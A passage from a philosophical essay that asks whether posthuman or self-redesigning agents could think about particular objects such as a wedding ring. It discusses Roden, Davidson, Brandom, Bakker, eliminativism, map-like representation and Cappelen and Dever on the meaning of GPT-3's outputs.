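The lack of strict laws wouldn't by itself trouble the agent much. Nobody has a strict law connecting a dose of anaesthetic with losing consciousness, but anaesthetists manage very well. Davidson accepted that people know many rough generalisations connecting the mental with the physical. Some philosophers who think psychology can be reduced to physical science reply that psychology may be no worse off than other sciences in this respect. Roden mentions this reply but sets it aside and assumes that Davidson is right.

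The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4. Anaesthetists can rely on rough rules because human bodies are similar and don't change much from one week to the next. A hyperplastic agent might redesign itself and find that the rules it had learned no longer hold.

An agent that can change any part of itself could still redesign its sense of smell and leave alone whatever it uses to think about rings. Davidson held that two events can't be exactly alike physically and differ mentally. So if everything a belief depends on stays the same, the belief stays too, and the agent can know this without any law linking particular circuits to particular beliefs. But it is difficult to know what a belief depends on. If beliefs depend on one another as closely as Davidson thought, new beliefs about metal might alter the agent's beliefs about rings, and it might have to hold a large part of itself fixed.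 Externalists would say that it also has to monitor its surroundings, because what it believes depends partly on them.

The agent could use physics to predict that it will leave its memory of the ring alone until Friday. Anomalous monism allows it to work out, from its circuits and the laws of physics, that it won't alter those particular circuits this week. The calculation might be extremely hard, but it doesn't involve any psychology, so the agent needn't predict what it will want on Thursday. It could instead install a lock that prevents changes until Friday, but if it couldn't remove the lock, it wouldn't be hyperplastic until then.

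The agent could also test changes on copies of itself. Suppose it wants a faster memory but doesn't want to forget the ring. It gives a copy the faster memory and puts that copy in the kitchen. If the copy goes to look for the ring when somebody mentions it, and keeps looking after finding a washer, the agent has good evidence about what the change does. The copy had the agent's present design until the change, so the agent isn't relying on rules from an earlier design.

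This method requires the agent to tell what the copy believes. Roden's conclusion implies that the agent can't, but he can't assume that conclusion in arguing for it. As long as the copy makes no further changes to itself, its design is stable, and we have no special reason to think it uninterpretable.

Roden's argument is therefore much more convincing about agents that alter themselves very often. An agent that redesigned itself once a year would leave others a whole year of behaviour to interpret between changes, while one that did so a thousand times a second would leave almost none. Roden's 2018 paper describes the idea of hyperplasticity as "salutary not demonstrative". He means it to show that our conceptions of agency may be too parochial to apply to minds very different from ours, and the argument supports this modest claim better than it supports a prediction.

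### What else beliefs are good for

Step 6 assumes that talk of beliefs is useful only for prediction. But if you tell a friend, "I think your ring is in the drawer," she learns where to look, even if you forget about it by this evening. People also talk about beliefs when they ask each other for reasons or argue over who was to blame. Philosophers who deny that psychology reduces to physics often say that physics leaves this out. An agent that couldn't predict its beliefs more than a few hours ahead could still ask whether it had good reasons for the ones it held earlier that day.

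A hyperplastic agent might also need the concept of belief to deal with humans, for example to predict where a woman will look for her lost ring. Roden claims only that the concept would lose its use among hyperplastic agents. An agent that kept the concept to deal with humans would also keep the idea that people represent things in one way rather than another, which it needs to think about human concepts.

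### What the agent's plans are about

If the whole argument succeeds, would the agent's states still be about anything? Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent has an "Agenda", because it won't tinker with itself at random. It will avoid changes that would kill it or take away its hyperplasticity, and it will try to bring about whatever else is on the Agenda. He argues that the Agenda can't be expressed in psychological terms and has to represent states that the agent can reliably infer from its physical make-up.

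But if the Agenda represents anything, some of the agent's states have content. An item such as "keep the memory store below 40 degrees" is about the memory store. To survive, an agent would presumably also need items about things outside it, such as the river that supplies its cooling water. If it can represent a river, it is hard to see why it couldn't represent a ring. If it needed five grams of gold for a new connector, its Agenda might include an item about fetching the ring on the kitchen table.

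Perhaps this makes it too easy for a state to be about something. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's point that we could equally say that a mousetrap wants to kill a mouse and believes that snapping will do it. But a mousetrap snaps at a pencil as readily as at a mouse, and nothing in it detects the mistake. The agent, by contrast, could find that it had picked up a brass ring, put it back and keep looking for a gold one.

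So even if talk of beliefs is useless to the agent, its states may be about things. A state can exist without anybody having a use for describing it, just as there is a number of hairs on your head that nobody has any use for. Interpretationism gives a better reason than uselessness to deny that the agent's states are about things, because it holds that a mind nobody could interpret has no beliefs or desires. The Agenda would still remain, unless beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes are the only states that can be about anything.

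### Bakker's crash space

The novelist R. Scott Bakker reaches a more drastic conclusion without relying on Davidson. Characters in his thriller *Neuropath* speak of a "semantic apocalypse", the point at which science eliminates meaning from people, as it already has from the rest of nature. Roden connects this idea with hyperplasticity.

Bakker's short story "Crash Space" is about people who can adjust their own emotions. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who commissioned the story for a philosophy journal, explains the idea behind it in *Crash spaces for ancestral ways of…* (2016). An emotion such as guilt can regulate your behaviour only if you can't turn it off at will. Once you turn your guilt down a little, you will feel less guilty about turning it down further, and it may be hard to reverse the change.

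In a postscript to his story *Crash Space*, Bakker (2017) gives a general reason to expect trouble. Our ancestors didn't need to know how brains work, so people understand one another by heuristics, quick methods that rely on cues. If you see a woman patting her pockets, you can tell that she has lost something without knowing anything about her neurons. This works only while the cue is reliably linked to what is going on inside her. A "crash space" is a situation where our methods seem to apply but don't work. Bakker thinks that changing our environment turns some situations into crash spaces, whereas changing our brains affects every situation at once. He suggests that even an apparently harmless change, such as gaining the ability to wipe painful memories, might destroy us.

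In a comment that appears in Synthetic Zero's *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015), Bakker puts the argument in five steps:

1. Heuristic thinking depends on stable backgrounds that people take for granted.
2. People understand one another by heuristic thinking.
3. So their understanding of one another depends on stable backgrounds.
4. Transhumanism involves transforming those backgrounds.
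5. So transhumanism involves the collapse of people's understanding of one another.

He adds that hyperplasticity would make the links between cues and inner states endlessly variable. Understanding anyone in terms of what they mean or want would then be impossible, and only reasoning about causes would still work.

The fourth step needs more support. Heuristics depend on only some parts of the background. If everyone acquired perfect pitch, we could still tell that a woman patting her pockets had lost something. When a cue fails, people can often find another. Someone whose colleague has a paralysed face soon stops looking for smiles and listens to his voice instead. This will work as long as people's inner states stay linked to some outward sign long enough for others to learn it.

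In an online discussion of the postscript, a reader suggests that people will cope by telling new stories about themselves. Bakker replies that stories about people rely on the same heuristics, so whatever disrupts the heuristics will disrupt the stories too. This is a good reply to the suggestion about stories, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn new cues.

A wedding ring is partly a cue, since strangers can learn from it that the wearer is attached to somebody. In a town where people could delete an attachment in the morning and restore it by evening, strangers would learn very little from a ring, and people might stop wearing them. But they could hardly complain that rings no longer meant anything unless they could still think about what rings used to mean.

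Even if people completely stopped understanding one another, it wouldn't follow that they had stopped thinking. To reach that stronger conclusion, Bakker needs his further claim that human thoughts never had intentionality. According to Conscious Entities (2015), which summarises some of his posts about alien philosophers, Bakker thinks that our minds did not evolve to examine themselves, and that when they try, they mistake gaps in their information for real features of the mind.

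In "On Alien Philosophy", Bakker argues that aliens whose biology was enough like ours would find themselves as puzzling as we find ourselves. If he is right about humans, nobody has ever had the ability to have thoughts about rings, so posthumans could lose only the impression of having it.

### Eliminativism and the charge that it refutes itself

Bakker's position is a form of eliminativism, which Paul Churchland defended in a well-known 1981 paper. Churchland argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires amounts to a theory of human behaviour, and that the theory is probably false. Rosenberg (2022) restates the case in *How to be an Eliminativist*. The theory is good at predicting what a few people nearby will do in the next few minutes, but it does worse with crowds, people far away and longer periods, and it hasn't improved in thousands of years.

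Rosenberg thinks neuroscience now offers a rival to explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Certain neurons in a rat's brain register the size and shape of the space around it, and others register the rat's direction and speed. Neurons called place cells combine this information. Researchers can tell where the rat is by looking at which place cells are firing, and can use other firing patterns to predict which path it will choose. Rosenberg says these processes do for the rat exactly what beliefs would do, without being anything like beliefs. He infers from the similarity of rat and human brains that humans don't have beliefs either.

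It isn't clear why this counts against beliefs rather than showing how brains produce them. Suppose experimenters change the lighting so that one box looks like another, and the rat's cells fire as they would in the other box. The rat turns left, towards food that isn't there. It seems natural to say the rat has mistaken one box for the other. Rosenberg could describe every pulse in its brain without mentioning a mistake, but Dennett's Martians could also describe every movement on Wall Street without mentioning the shares being traded.

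Veit distinguishes the Churchlands' view, that there are no propositional attitudes in people's heads, from global content eliminativism, the stronger view that nothing has content at all. People often confuse the two, but someone who agrees with the Churchlands can still hold that the sentences of a shared language have content. Veit defends the stronger view and argues that it should now be the default, because philosophers have tried for more than forty years to explain content in physical terms and failed. But forty years is not very long. People knew for thousands of years that children resemble their parents before anyone could explain heredity physically.

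Only the global view would imply that posthumans can't think about rings, and it would imply the same about us. Someone can deny that there are propositional attitudes and still hold that minds represent things. Churchland, for example, later argued that brains represent the world through patterns of activity that work rather like maps and not like sentences.

Critics such as Lynne Rudder Baker and Paul Boghossian have worried that eliminativism refutes itself. If nobody believes anything, nobody believes eliminativism. And if no sentence has content, "Nothing has content" has no content either, so it is hard to see how that sentence could be true.

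Churchland replied with a parody in which someone thinks that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. This person argues that anyone who denies this must have no vital spirit, and so must be dead, which makes the denial meaningless. The mistake is to use the disputed theory to describe the person who rejects it. But eliminativists still need another account of what they are doing when they say there are no beliefs.

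Parent (2022), in *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, offers an account of how eliminativists could assert their view without believing it, though he is agnostic about whether eliminativism is true. He says that people "uphold" a sentence if they are disposed to utter it under normal conditions, meaning the conditions that explain why speakers go on using it. English speakers go on using "A cat is on the mat" because their hearers can infer from it that a cat is on the mat, as they can infer the temperature from a thermometer. Eliminativists can therefore uphold "There are no beliefs" without believing anything. They can also call it true, because calling a sentence true adds nothing to affirming it.

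Other critics say we know by introspection that we have thoughts. Rosenberg regards this as an illusion. Parent takes him to mean that certain sensations, which represent nothing, cause people to utter false sentences such as "It seems to me that I am sitting by the fire". On this reading, the illusion is not itself a thought with false content. A posthuman without these sensations might never feel any urge to say that it has thoughts, but we could infer little from that about whether it could keep track of a ring.

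Parent's reply makes eliminativism look consistent but also less threatening. If truth can require so little, reference presumably can too. An eliminativist could say that "ring" refers to rings and there is nothing more to explain. We could then ask whether a posthuman can do what humans do when they uphold "The ring is on the table", such as going to the table, picking up the ring, and taking the sentence back if the object turns out to be a bottle top. This is close to asking whether the posthuman can think about the ring.

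### Maps without sentences

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that a mind that doesn't think in sentences might think with something like maps. We can rearrange the parts of a map to represent different situations, as we can rearrange words. But the order of words in a sentence follows grammatical rules, while the marks on a map have the same spatial relations as the things they represent.

Suppose a map of the kitchen has ten marks on it, including one for the ring and one for the toaster. It shows the distances between all forty-five pairs of objects. If somebody moves the ring, you only have to move its mark to correct all nine distances that involve the ring. If you had written the forty-five distances down as sentences, you would have to correct nine of them. The map can also misrepresent where the ring is without containing any sentences, for example by showing it behind the toaster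 when it is in the sink.

A map can represent the ring in more than one way. It might record only that there is gold at a certain spot, in which case it would stay accurate if somebody swapped the ring for another gold ring. Or it might have a mark for the ring itself, which the map's keeper moves whenever the ring moves. If the ring is carried to another room in a handbag, the mark goes with it, much as a mental file stays with the thing it is about. Only this second kind of map seems to support object-directed thought about the particular ring.

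In a passage that Veit quotes, Rosenberg suggests that maps store information without sentences "and so perhaps nonpropositionally". Rosenberg is right to hedge, because a "that" clause can express some of what a map shows. We can say that the map shows that the ring is behind the toaster, though this leaves out most of what it shows. So a mind that thought with maps might have states quite close to beliefs.

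In his 2022 paper, Rosenberg denies that the rat's neurons map its surroundings, because their physical arrangement doesn't match the layout of the space. By that standard, a satnav doesn't contain a map either. It stores roads as numbers, and the numbers for two neighbouring streets may be far apart on the chip. It can still guide drivers because it can calculate from those numbers how the streets connect. A posthuman's maps could be equally hard to recognise from the outside.

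Maps are one way a networked collective could think about the ring in a non-symbolic workspace. Suppose one unit, by the sink, registers something small and shiny 40 centimetres to the left, and another, at the door, registers something small and shiny two metres away. Both units have also registered the sink and the door, so the collective can line up their maps by matching these landmarks. If the two shiny things are in the same place on the combined map, the collective merges them into one mark. It can then send the closest unit to pick up the ring, without the units having to communicate in words.

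Camp acknowledges that maps have trouble with very general information, such as that somebody somewhere has lost a ring. A map has to put its marks in particular places. Maps can more easily represent uncertainty about one object. If the collective thought the ring was probably in the kitchen, it could shade the kitchen dark and the bathroom light. It is harder to see how shading could represent the thought that if the owner sold the ring, she would regret it.

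A family tree maps marriages by drawing a short line between two names, and small portraits would work as well as names. Neither the line nor the word "married" explains what marriage is, so the reader has to know that already. The collective might treat the line as people treat the word. For example, it might expect the two people to live together and to be upset if one betrays the other. If it also connected such a line with the mark for the ring, it would have at least part of the concept *wedding ring*.

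The collective could also use maps to represent what somebody thinks. Suppose the ring has fallen behind the toaster, but its owner is searching the bathroom. The collective could attach a smaller map to its mark for the owner, place the ring's mark in the bathroom on that map, and use it to predict where she will look next. It would then be treating her as someone with a false belief, even though it would have no word for "belief".

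## Arguments that all thinkers must share a basic form of thought

The networked collective could keep track of the ring with maps, without ever using a sentence. If it did, Davidson would have denied that it believes the ring is behind the toaster, or believes anything else. He and several other philosophers have argued that every thinker must meet certain conditions, whatever its material or origin. If they are right, no mind could be wholly cut off from ours, and posthumans couldn't be as strange as Roden suggests.

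In *The Concept of the Posthuman*, Wennemann (2016) asks whether we could recognise a posthuman as a person if it fitted none of our ideas about what a person is. He says Roden's account "seems to break the bounds of sense" because it tries to conceive of a being beyond our grasp. But this objection would limit what posthumans can think about only if every mind must be recognisable as a mind.

Interpretationism implies that all thinkers must share a basic form of thought, because it makes having beliefs depend on being interpretable. As Roskies explains, it also holds that the best interpretation of a creature's behaviour settles which beliefs and desires it has. But if other posthumans count as interpreters, some very strange minds could qualify as believers. Davidson set a stricter standard, since he thought anything we could call a language must be translatable into ours.

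### A language that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) discusses the popular idea that different cultures or periods organise the world with different systems of concepts. He suggests translation as the test, so that two people have different conceptual schemes only if we can't translate one's language into the other's.

If we couldn't translate anything a posthuman said, we would need some other reason to call its noises a language. One answer is that they organise the world. Davidson replies that you can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. Likewise, a language that organises the world must deal with the things in it, and if it picks out the things we pick out, we can begin to translate it.

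Another answer is that the language fits experience. Davidson thinks that fitting all the possible evidence amounts to being true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and he argues that we can't make sense of this. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to specify when each of its sentences is true. A theory for German would include the statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into English. We couldn't write any such statement for an untranslatable language, so Davidson concludes that we have no idea what it would be for its sentences to be true.

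Each generation of posthumans might be able to translate the language of the one before it, even if the twentieth generation spoke a language that no human could translate. Davidson considers a similar case: we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If a Saturnian told us that he was translating Plutonian, we ought to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian.

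This doubt seems excessive. Suppose a Saturnian listens to a Plutonian for an hour and then tells us that our missing ring is under the third floorboard, and it is. After a hundred successes like this, we would have good reason to think that he was translating. But Davidson could answer that we now have a translation of some Plutonian, since we know what Plutonians say about rings and floorboards. The successes would give us no evidence about the parts of Plutonian that were never put into Saturnian for us.

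Davidson then turns to partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend with good eyesight and a clear view sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. He probably uses the word "yawl" differently than we do, though he may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. To interpret anyone, we have to decide what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can start only by assuming that most of what they believe is true. Davidson calls this assumption charity and says that every interpreter has to make it.

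The principle of charity doesn't always determine what someone means. If a posthuman thinks about kitchen-rings, we could translate its word as "ring" and count many of its beliefs as false, or as "kitchen-ring" and count them as true. Davidson holds that no general principle can force us to treat such a difference as one of belief rather than concepts. With either translation, we can understand the posthuman well enough to know which piece of gold it is thinking about.

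Davidson thinks that if we can't make sense of saying that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are all the same either, so he doesn't conclude that all speakers share one scheme. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates earlier in his argument, when he moves from the claim that no language is untranslatable to the claim that there are no alternative schemes.

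### People with a mental age of nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel answers Davidson with the case of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and they know a lot about the world, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. We can imagine a whole species like this, whose language we could translate into part of ours. If this species existed and we didn't, there would still be truths its members couldn't conceive of, though nobody would know them. Nagel thinks we are probably in the same position, whether or not any higher beings exist who could tell us what we are missing.

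One of the nine-year-olds might suspect that there are things none of them could ever understand. If another used Davidson's argument to tell her that this suspicion made no sense, he would be wrong.

Davidson could say that these people share a great many beliefs with us, so the case involves only a partial failure of translation. That seems right. Nagel gives good reason to think that posthumans could have concepts we could never acquire, but his case doesn't show that a mind could share nothing with ours.

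Understanding is one-sided here, as it is between a parent and a four-year-old. People who learn relativity keep the concept *ring*. Davidson says in passing that he will neglect such asymmetries. But adults understand the nine-year-olds so easily because they can do nearly everything the nine-year-olds can, and more. A posthuman might have gained some abilities and lost others, so it might not understand humans as easily.

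### Whether believers need a language

Davidson's argument that belief requires language is about the believer rather than its interpreters. Roskies reconstructs it like this:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has a language.

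Roskies argues that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both the second and third steps true. Having the concept might mean understanding that somebody else can have a false belief. In the classic tests, children don't manage this until about four, although at two or three they already tell people what they want and think. If those tests are right, the second step is false. Some later experiments, which don't require children to speak, suggest that babies understand false beliefs, which would make the third step false. Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of these later experiments, but Roskies's argument works if either result holds.

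Having the concept might instead mean understanding that the world can differ from how you take it to be. Davidson thought surprise was a sign of this. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen as they watched. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if only one toy was there. Monkeys and apes also look longer when something unexpected happens. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't require language.

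A self-checkout machine can also detect an unexpected item, but nobody thinks it has the concept of belief. Davidson could say that real surprise involves noticing that you were wrong, and that looking at something for longer doesn't show that you noticed this.

Or perhaps having the concept means being able to attribute mental states to others. In an experiment that Roskies describes, low-ranking primates approached food near a dominant male only when he couldn't see it. They seem to have known what he could see, though this doesn't show that they thought of him as having beliefs. Roskies admits that the evidence is weakest here. Still, Davidson would need to argue that believers must be able to attribute beliefs to others, and that this takes language, and she thinks he hasn't done so.

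Davidson also doubted that we can say exactly what an animal without language thinks. A dog may know that its master is home. But if its master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, does the dog also know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Davidson said we have no real idea how to settle this. Roskies replies that even if language always has definite content, other things may have it too. The question hardly matters for object-directed thought, because the dog has been waiting for that particular man however it thinks of him. Similarly, a posthuman without language could be looking for one particular ring even if none of our words quite captured how it thought of the ring.

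### Two lionesses and a gazelle

In *Externalisms*, Davidson gives a third argument, about what makes a thought concern one thing rather than another. When a woman sees her ring and thinks that it is gold, the causes of her thought include the ring, the light from it, the activity in her optic nerve and the Big Bang. Why is her thought about the ring and not about one of the other causes?

Davidson's answer involves a second creature. When you say that a lioness is reacting to the gazelle she stalks, you may be picking out the gazelle only because it caught your own attention. When two lionesses hunt it together, they share the gazelle, where their lines of sight meet, but not the activity in their brains or the light entering their eyes. Each can also watch the other react to it. Davidson compares this to triangulation, which locates something by taking its direction from two places.

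A second creature also makes mistakes possible. All the sunflowers in a field turn towards the sun, but they aren't applying a concept, because they can't misapply one. If two creatures usually both react to cows, but only one reacts to a model of a cow, each can notice the difference. Davidson claims that a triangle like this is necessary for thought, but not that it is sufficient.

Two people's lines of sight don't single out the ring as neatly as Davidson suggests, because the lamp above the table and the jeweller who made the ring are also common causes of what they see. Ludwig argues in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation helps little with the problem Davidson wanted it to solve. Roskies adds that triangulation doesn't seem to require speech, since acting together could work just as well. She also points out that a creature must already regard its partner as part of the outside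 world before the partner can help it form the idea of an outside world.

Even if Davidson is right that a thinker needs company, that company need not be human. On his view, a mind built from scratch and kept isolated would have no thoughts, but two posthumans could triangulate with each other. What they thought about would depend on what they both reacted to. If they had only heat sensors, their first shared topic in the kitchen would probably be the oven. They would come to think about the ring only if it affected what they did together.

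### Brandom on giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom agrees with Davidson that belief requires language, but he thinks interpretationism fails to explain what makes someone an interpreter. Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* explains the objection. Dennett counts a frog that catches flies as a believer if the intentional stance works on it. Brandom thinks the frog then has beliefs only because we interpret it. Interpreting the frog also takes a mind, so an account of minds has to cover interpreters too. If everyone's thoughts depended on an interpreter as the frog's do, nobody would have thoughts of their own with which to begin interpreting.

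Brandom's solution is to look for creatures that treat one another as having reasons. A parrot trained to squawk "That's gold" whenever it sees gold may be as reliable as a jeweller. But when the jeweller says it, she commits herself to other claims, such as that the thing is metal and won't rust, and other people can ask her how she knows. On Brandom's account, her words have content because of their place in this practice of giving and asking for reasons. The practice has rules for making a claim in response to what you see, for moving from one claim to another, and for acting on a claim, for example by locking the gold in a safe.

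Speakers keep track of what everyone is committed to and entitled to, like people keeping score in a game. Roden gives the example of someone who sees a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper. She is entitled to claim that Spider-Man is climbing the building, but not that Peter Parker is, until someone reliable tells her that they are the same person.

This account faces the same problem as holism about concepts. What follows from a claim depends on what else the speaker believes, so people with different beliefs seem to mean different things. Brandom answers that speakers can communicate without sharing all their beliefs, because they can report in their own words what someone else's claim is about.

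Suppose a jeweller mistakenly gives a woman another ring in place of her own, and she holds it up and says, "This is the ring I was married with." The jeweller, who knows it isn't, can report her belief in two ways. He can say that she believes she is holding the ring she was married with, which is how she would put it herself. He can also say that she believes, *of the ring he gave her by mistake*, that she was married with it. She would reject the italicised description, which expresses his view of what she is holding, but it still identifies what her claim is about and shows why it is false.

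A posthuman could do the same. It might describe the ring in terms of a physics that no human understands, and report that the woman believes of that object that it was a present from her husband. She could report that the posthuman believes something about her wedding ring, involving fields, that she can't follow. They would then have a common topic, even if they agreed on almost nothing else about it.

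The method works less well for reporting what she believes about the thing. To say that she believes it is *a wedding ring*, the posthuman needs a way to express that concept too. If it has none, it can only quote her, like Williams's anthropologist with his phrase "what they call *F*". Brandom's account is therefore better at explaining how a posthuman could keep thinking about the same objects as us than how it could keep our concepts.

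### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Davidson and Brandom were not writing about posthumans, but their views imply that posthumans must resemble us in important ways. Roden calls this kind of position "anthropologically bounded posthumanism" and sets out its reasoning roughly as follows:

1. There are conditions on thought and action that every agent satisfies.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions apply to all agents.
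3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the conditions.
5. Posthumans would be agents.
6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy them too.

Brandom's conditions for thinking would include taking part in a practice of giving reasons. Wennemann reaches a similar conclusion in an earlier book, which ties being a person to being able to see oneself as a member of a community. On these views, a posthuman might have a strange body and strange habits, but it would be social and would probably use language.

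Roden's position, unbounded posthumanism, is that we can't know this in advance. Posthumans might talk and give reasons, or they might be different in ways we can't imagine, and we may find out only by making or becoming them. Someone can agree with Roden and still accept the first step, because there might be conditions on all agents that humans can't discover by thinking about themselves. Before there were balloons, anyone who thought about birds, bats and insects could have wrongly concluded that whatever flies must have wings.

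The unbounded view therefore doesn't tell us that posthumans without language could think. It tells us only that nobody has ruled them out.

### Plus, quus and the ticket-taker

To show that Brandom hasn't ruled them out, Roden asks what makes a community follow one rule rather than another. He uses an example from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and has always got the right answer. Her answers fit the rule for "plus", but they also fit a rule for "quus", which gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. By this rule, 20 quus 30 is 50, but 60 quus 70 is 5. Nothing she has done so far shows which rule she was following.

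The same problem arises for words. Everyone's use of "horse" so far is also consistent with the word meaning "a horse observed before the year 30,000 or a cat not observed before then."

Perhaps the girl's rule depends on what she would say if we asked her about larger numbers. Brandom rejects this because it leaves no room for mistakes. People can break a rule, but he thinks they can't act against their own dispositions. If the girl were so tired that she would answer 5, the proposal would imply that she was following the rule for quus correctly.

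The philosophers John Heil and C. B. Martin reply that a fragile glass is still fragile when something, such as thick packing, stops it from breaking. Similarly, the girl might really be disposed to add even though tiredness was blocking the disposition. If this works, somebody could follow a rule, and break it, without belonging to a community, and so could a solitary posthuman.

Brandom relies on the community instead. He thinks rules exist because people treat some actions as correct and others as incorrect. He accepts that creatures without language came first, so he needs to explain how they could have begun to treat actions this way before they had thoughts with definite content. His model is a ticket-taker who opens the door for people with tickets and turns everyone else away. Tickets authorise people to enter because the ticket-taker treats them as doing so.

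Anandi Hattiangadi and Daniel Dennett object that the original problem comes back. When the ticket-taker lets someone in, he may be following the rule "admit anyone with a ticket" or the rule "admit anyone with a ticket who was born within five miles of here". Or he may have made a mistake in following the rule "admit nobody". His behaviour fits all of these rules, just as the girl's answers fit both plus and quus.

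If the ticket-taker has one of these rules in mind, that would settle the question, but only by assuming that he already has thoughts with definite content, which is what Brandom wanted to explain. If the rule is instead whatever an ideal interpreter would say it was, the account relies on an interpreter, which Brandom also wanted to explain. Roden concludes that such accounts are unilluminating rather than false, and that they can't show what all possible minds must be like.

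Roden's objection is a convincing criticism of Brandom's story about how rules began, but it doesn't show that thought could exist without a practice of giving reasons. A language might be necessary for thought even if nobody can explain how the first one got started. Roden also faces a version of the problem. If a posthuman has never spoken to anybody, something must still make its state about rings rather than about things that are rings until the year 30,000 and teapots afterwards. A teleosemanticist would appeal to the state's history, and Heil and Martin would appeal to real dispositions. If neither answer works, a posthuman without language is no better off than the ticket-taker.

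### Reason without the human body

Some philosophers sympathetic to Brandom welcome radical changes to human beings but think reason could survive them. According to Roden, Reza Negarestani identifies humanity with the power to revise, by giving reasons, what it is to be human. On this view, minds could become very unlike ours but would still have to answer to standards they share with others.

Ray Brassier connects this power with freedom. According to Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Brassier thinks a free system follows rules and can also state them in language and change them. Brassier says that acknowledging a rule "requires no appeal to the awareness of a conscious self", because a mechanism that recognises the relevant situation can trigger the acknowledgement. If he is right, a swarm that never thought of itself as "I" could still reason and hold its units to rules for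 tracking the ring.

Roden doubts that skilled action always depends on rules, and discusses Brassier's own example of musical improvisation. Jazz students learn what look like rules for replacing one chord with another, but Roden thinks these work more like recipes, which shape what players and listeners expect. For centuries, teachers told composers to follow a large leap in a melody with a step in the other direction. The music psychologist David Huron found that if any composers deliberately followed this rule, they must have deliberately broken it about as often. Even so, listeners who expect the step are right about 70 per cent of the time, so the supposed rule is a fairly good way to predict melodies.

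This supports Roden's claim about music but is less helpful about thought. A solo doesn't have to be about anything, and a surprising chord isn't false. But someone who says the ring is in the drawer when it is in the sink has got something wrong, and Brandom and Brassier want to use rules to explain this kind of error.

Wolfendale, in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, gives a fuller account of why reason might be separable from the human body. He thinks that animals represent their surroundings in ways that evolved to solve a limited range of problems. Language removes this limit because a sentence could, in principle, turn out to be relevant to anything. In his example, humans evolved to judge how heavy things feel on Earth, and that sense is of little use under different gravity. But physicists define mass by its precise relations to force and acceleration, and anyone who learns these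 relations can apply the concept far from Earth.

A posthuman who lived in orbit and had never felt weight might still understand that a ring has a mass of five grams. Wolfendale says that the system of reason could occupy "entirely alien somatic forms", meaning bodies nothing like ours.

Wolfendale also describes how reason might have begun. Early humans broke tasks into parts that they could copy and teach. Words started out as tools for coordinating particular tasks and later became part of a general practice, with rules about which sentences follow from which. This sequence is plausible and meets Roden's demand that reason should emerge gradually. But it doesn't explain what made an early group follow one rule rather than another, so it leaves the problem of the ticket-taker unsolved.

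### What shared reasoning would leave out

Even if Davidson is right and we could translate any posthuman's language into ours, it wouldn't follow that the posthuman could translate ours into its own. Imagine posthumans who talk only about temperatures, pumps and cooling water. They have true and false beliefs, correct one another's mistakes and satisfy every condition Davidson lays down. We could translate everything they say into English, but they would have no word for rings and no interest in adding one to their language.

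If one of these posthumans tried to interpret us, it would have to be charitable. It couldn't treat most of what we say about rings as false, because then it would have no reason to think we were talking about rings. So it would have to work out what makes our ordinary remarks about them true, and would probably add a word for "ring" to its language. But even if every believer has to interpret somebody, the posthumans could interpret one another instead of us.

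On Brandom's account, posthumans who want to learn more can ask. Someone who has never heard of cricket can ask what it means for a batsman to be out leg before wicket, and keep asking until the rule makes sense. A posthuman that gives and asks for reasons could likewise ask the ring's owner what follows from calling something a wedding ring. She might answer that whoever wears it has probably made a promise.

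On Brandom's view, nobody can make a claim without taking on commitments and holding other people to theirs. A posthuman that makes claims would therefore already understand part of what a wedding vow is, because a vow is a commitment. But if it had only ever promised to deliver cooling water on time, it might understand that a husband had broken his word without understanding why his wife threw her ring across the kitchen.

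## Content fixed in ways unlike ours

Posthumans who talk only about cooling water still make claims, and in that respect they are like us. Suppose instead that a posthuman has an internal state that switches on whenever it is near the wedding ring on the kitchen table, and that nothing else about it looks familiar. It could differ from us in several ways:

- The state might have alien content, meaning that no human concept matches what it represents. It might stand for a category that takes in the ring, an unpaid debt and one particular kind of silence.
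- The state might have an alien metasemantics. A metasemantics is an account of what makes words or thoughts have the contents they have. The state might mean just what we mean by "wedding ring", but because of facts that would never give a human word its meaning.
- The state might not represent anything. It might only help to keep the posthuman running, as sweat cools a runner without being about the heat.

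Cappelen and Dever point out that alien content and alien metasemantics (content being fixed in ways unlike ours) can occur separately. They discuss GPT-3, an early language model. If its outputs mean anything, they may get their meaning from English conventions. But GPT-3 learned from text collected by Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so the meaning might instead depend on how that archive extracts and stores text. In that case, GPT-3's "snow is white" could mean that snow is white, but for a different reason than when we say it, or it could mean something else.

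### Contents without a human counterpart

Cappelen and Dever imagine a region where people start dying younger and nobody knows why. A machine receives the region's medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic records. It finds a crucial factor and points to some examples of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may turn out to be a known parasite, or it may be something that we wouldn't call a disease and have no other word for.

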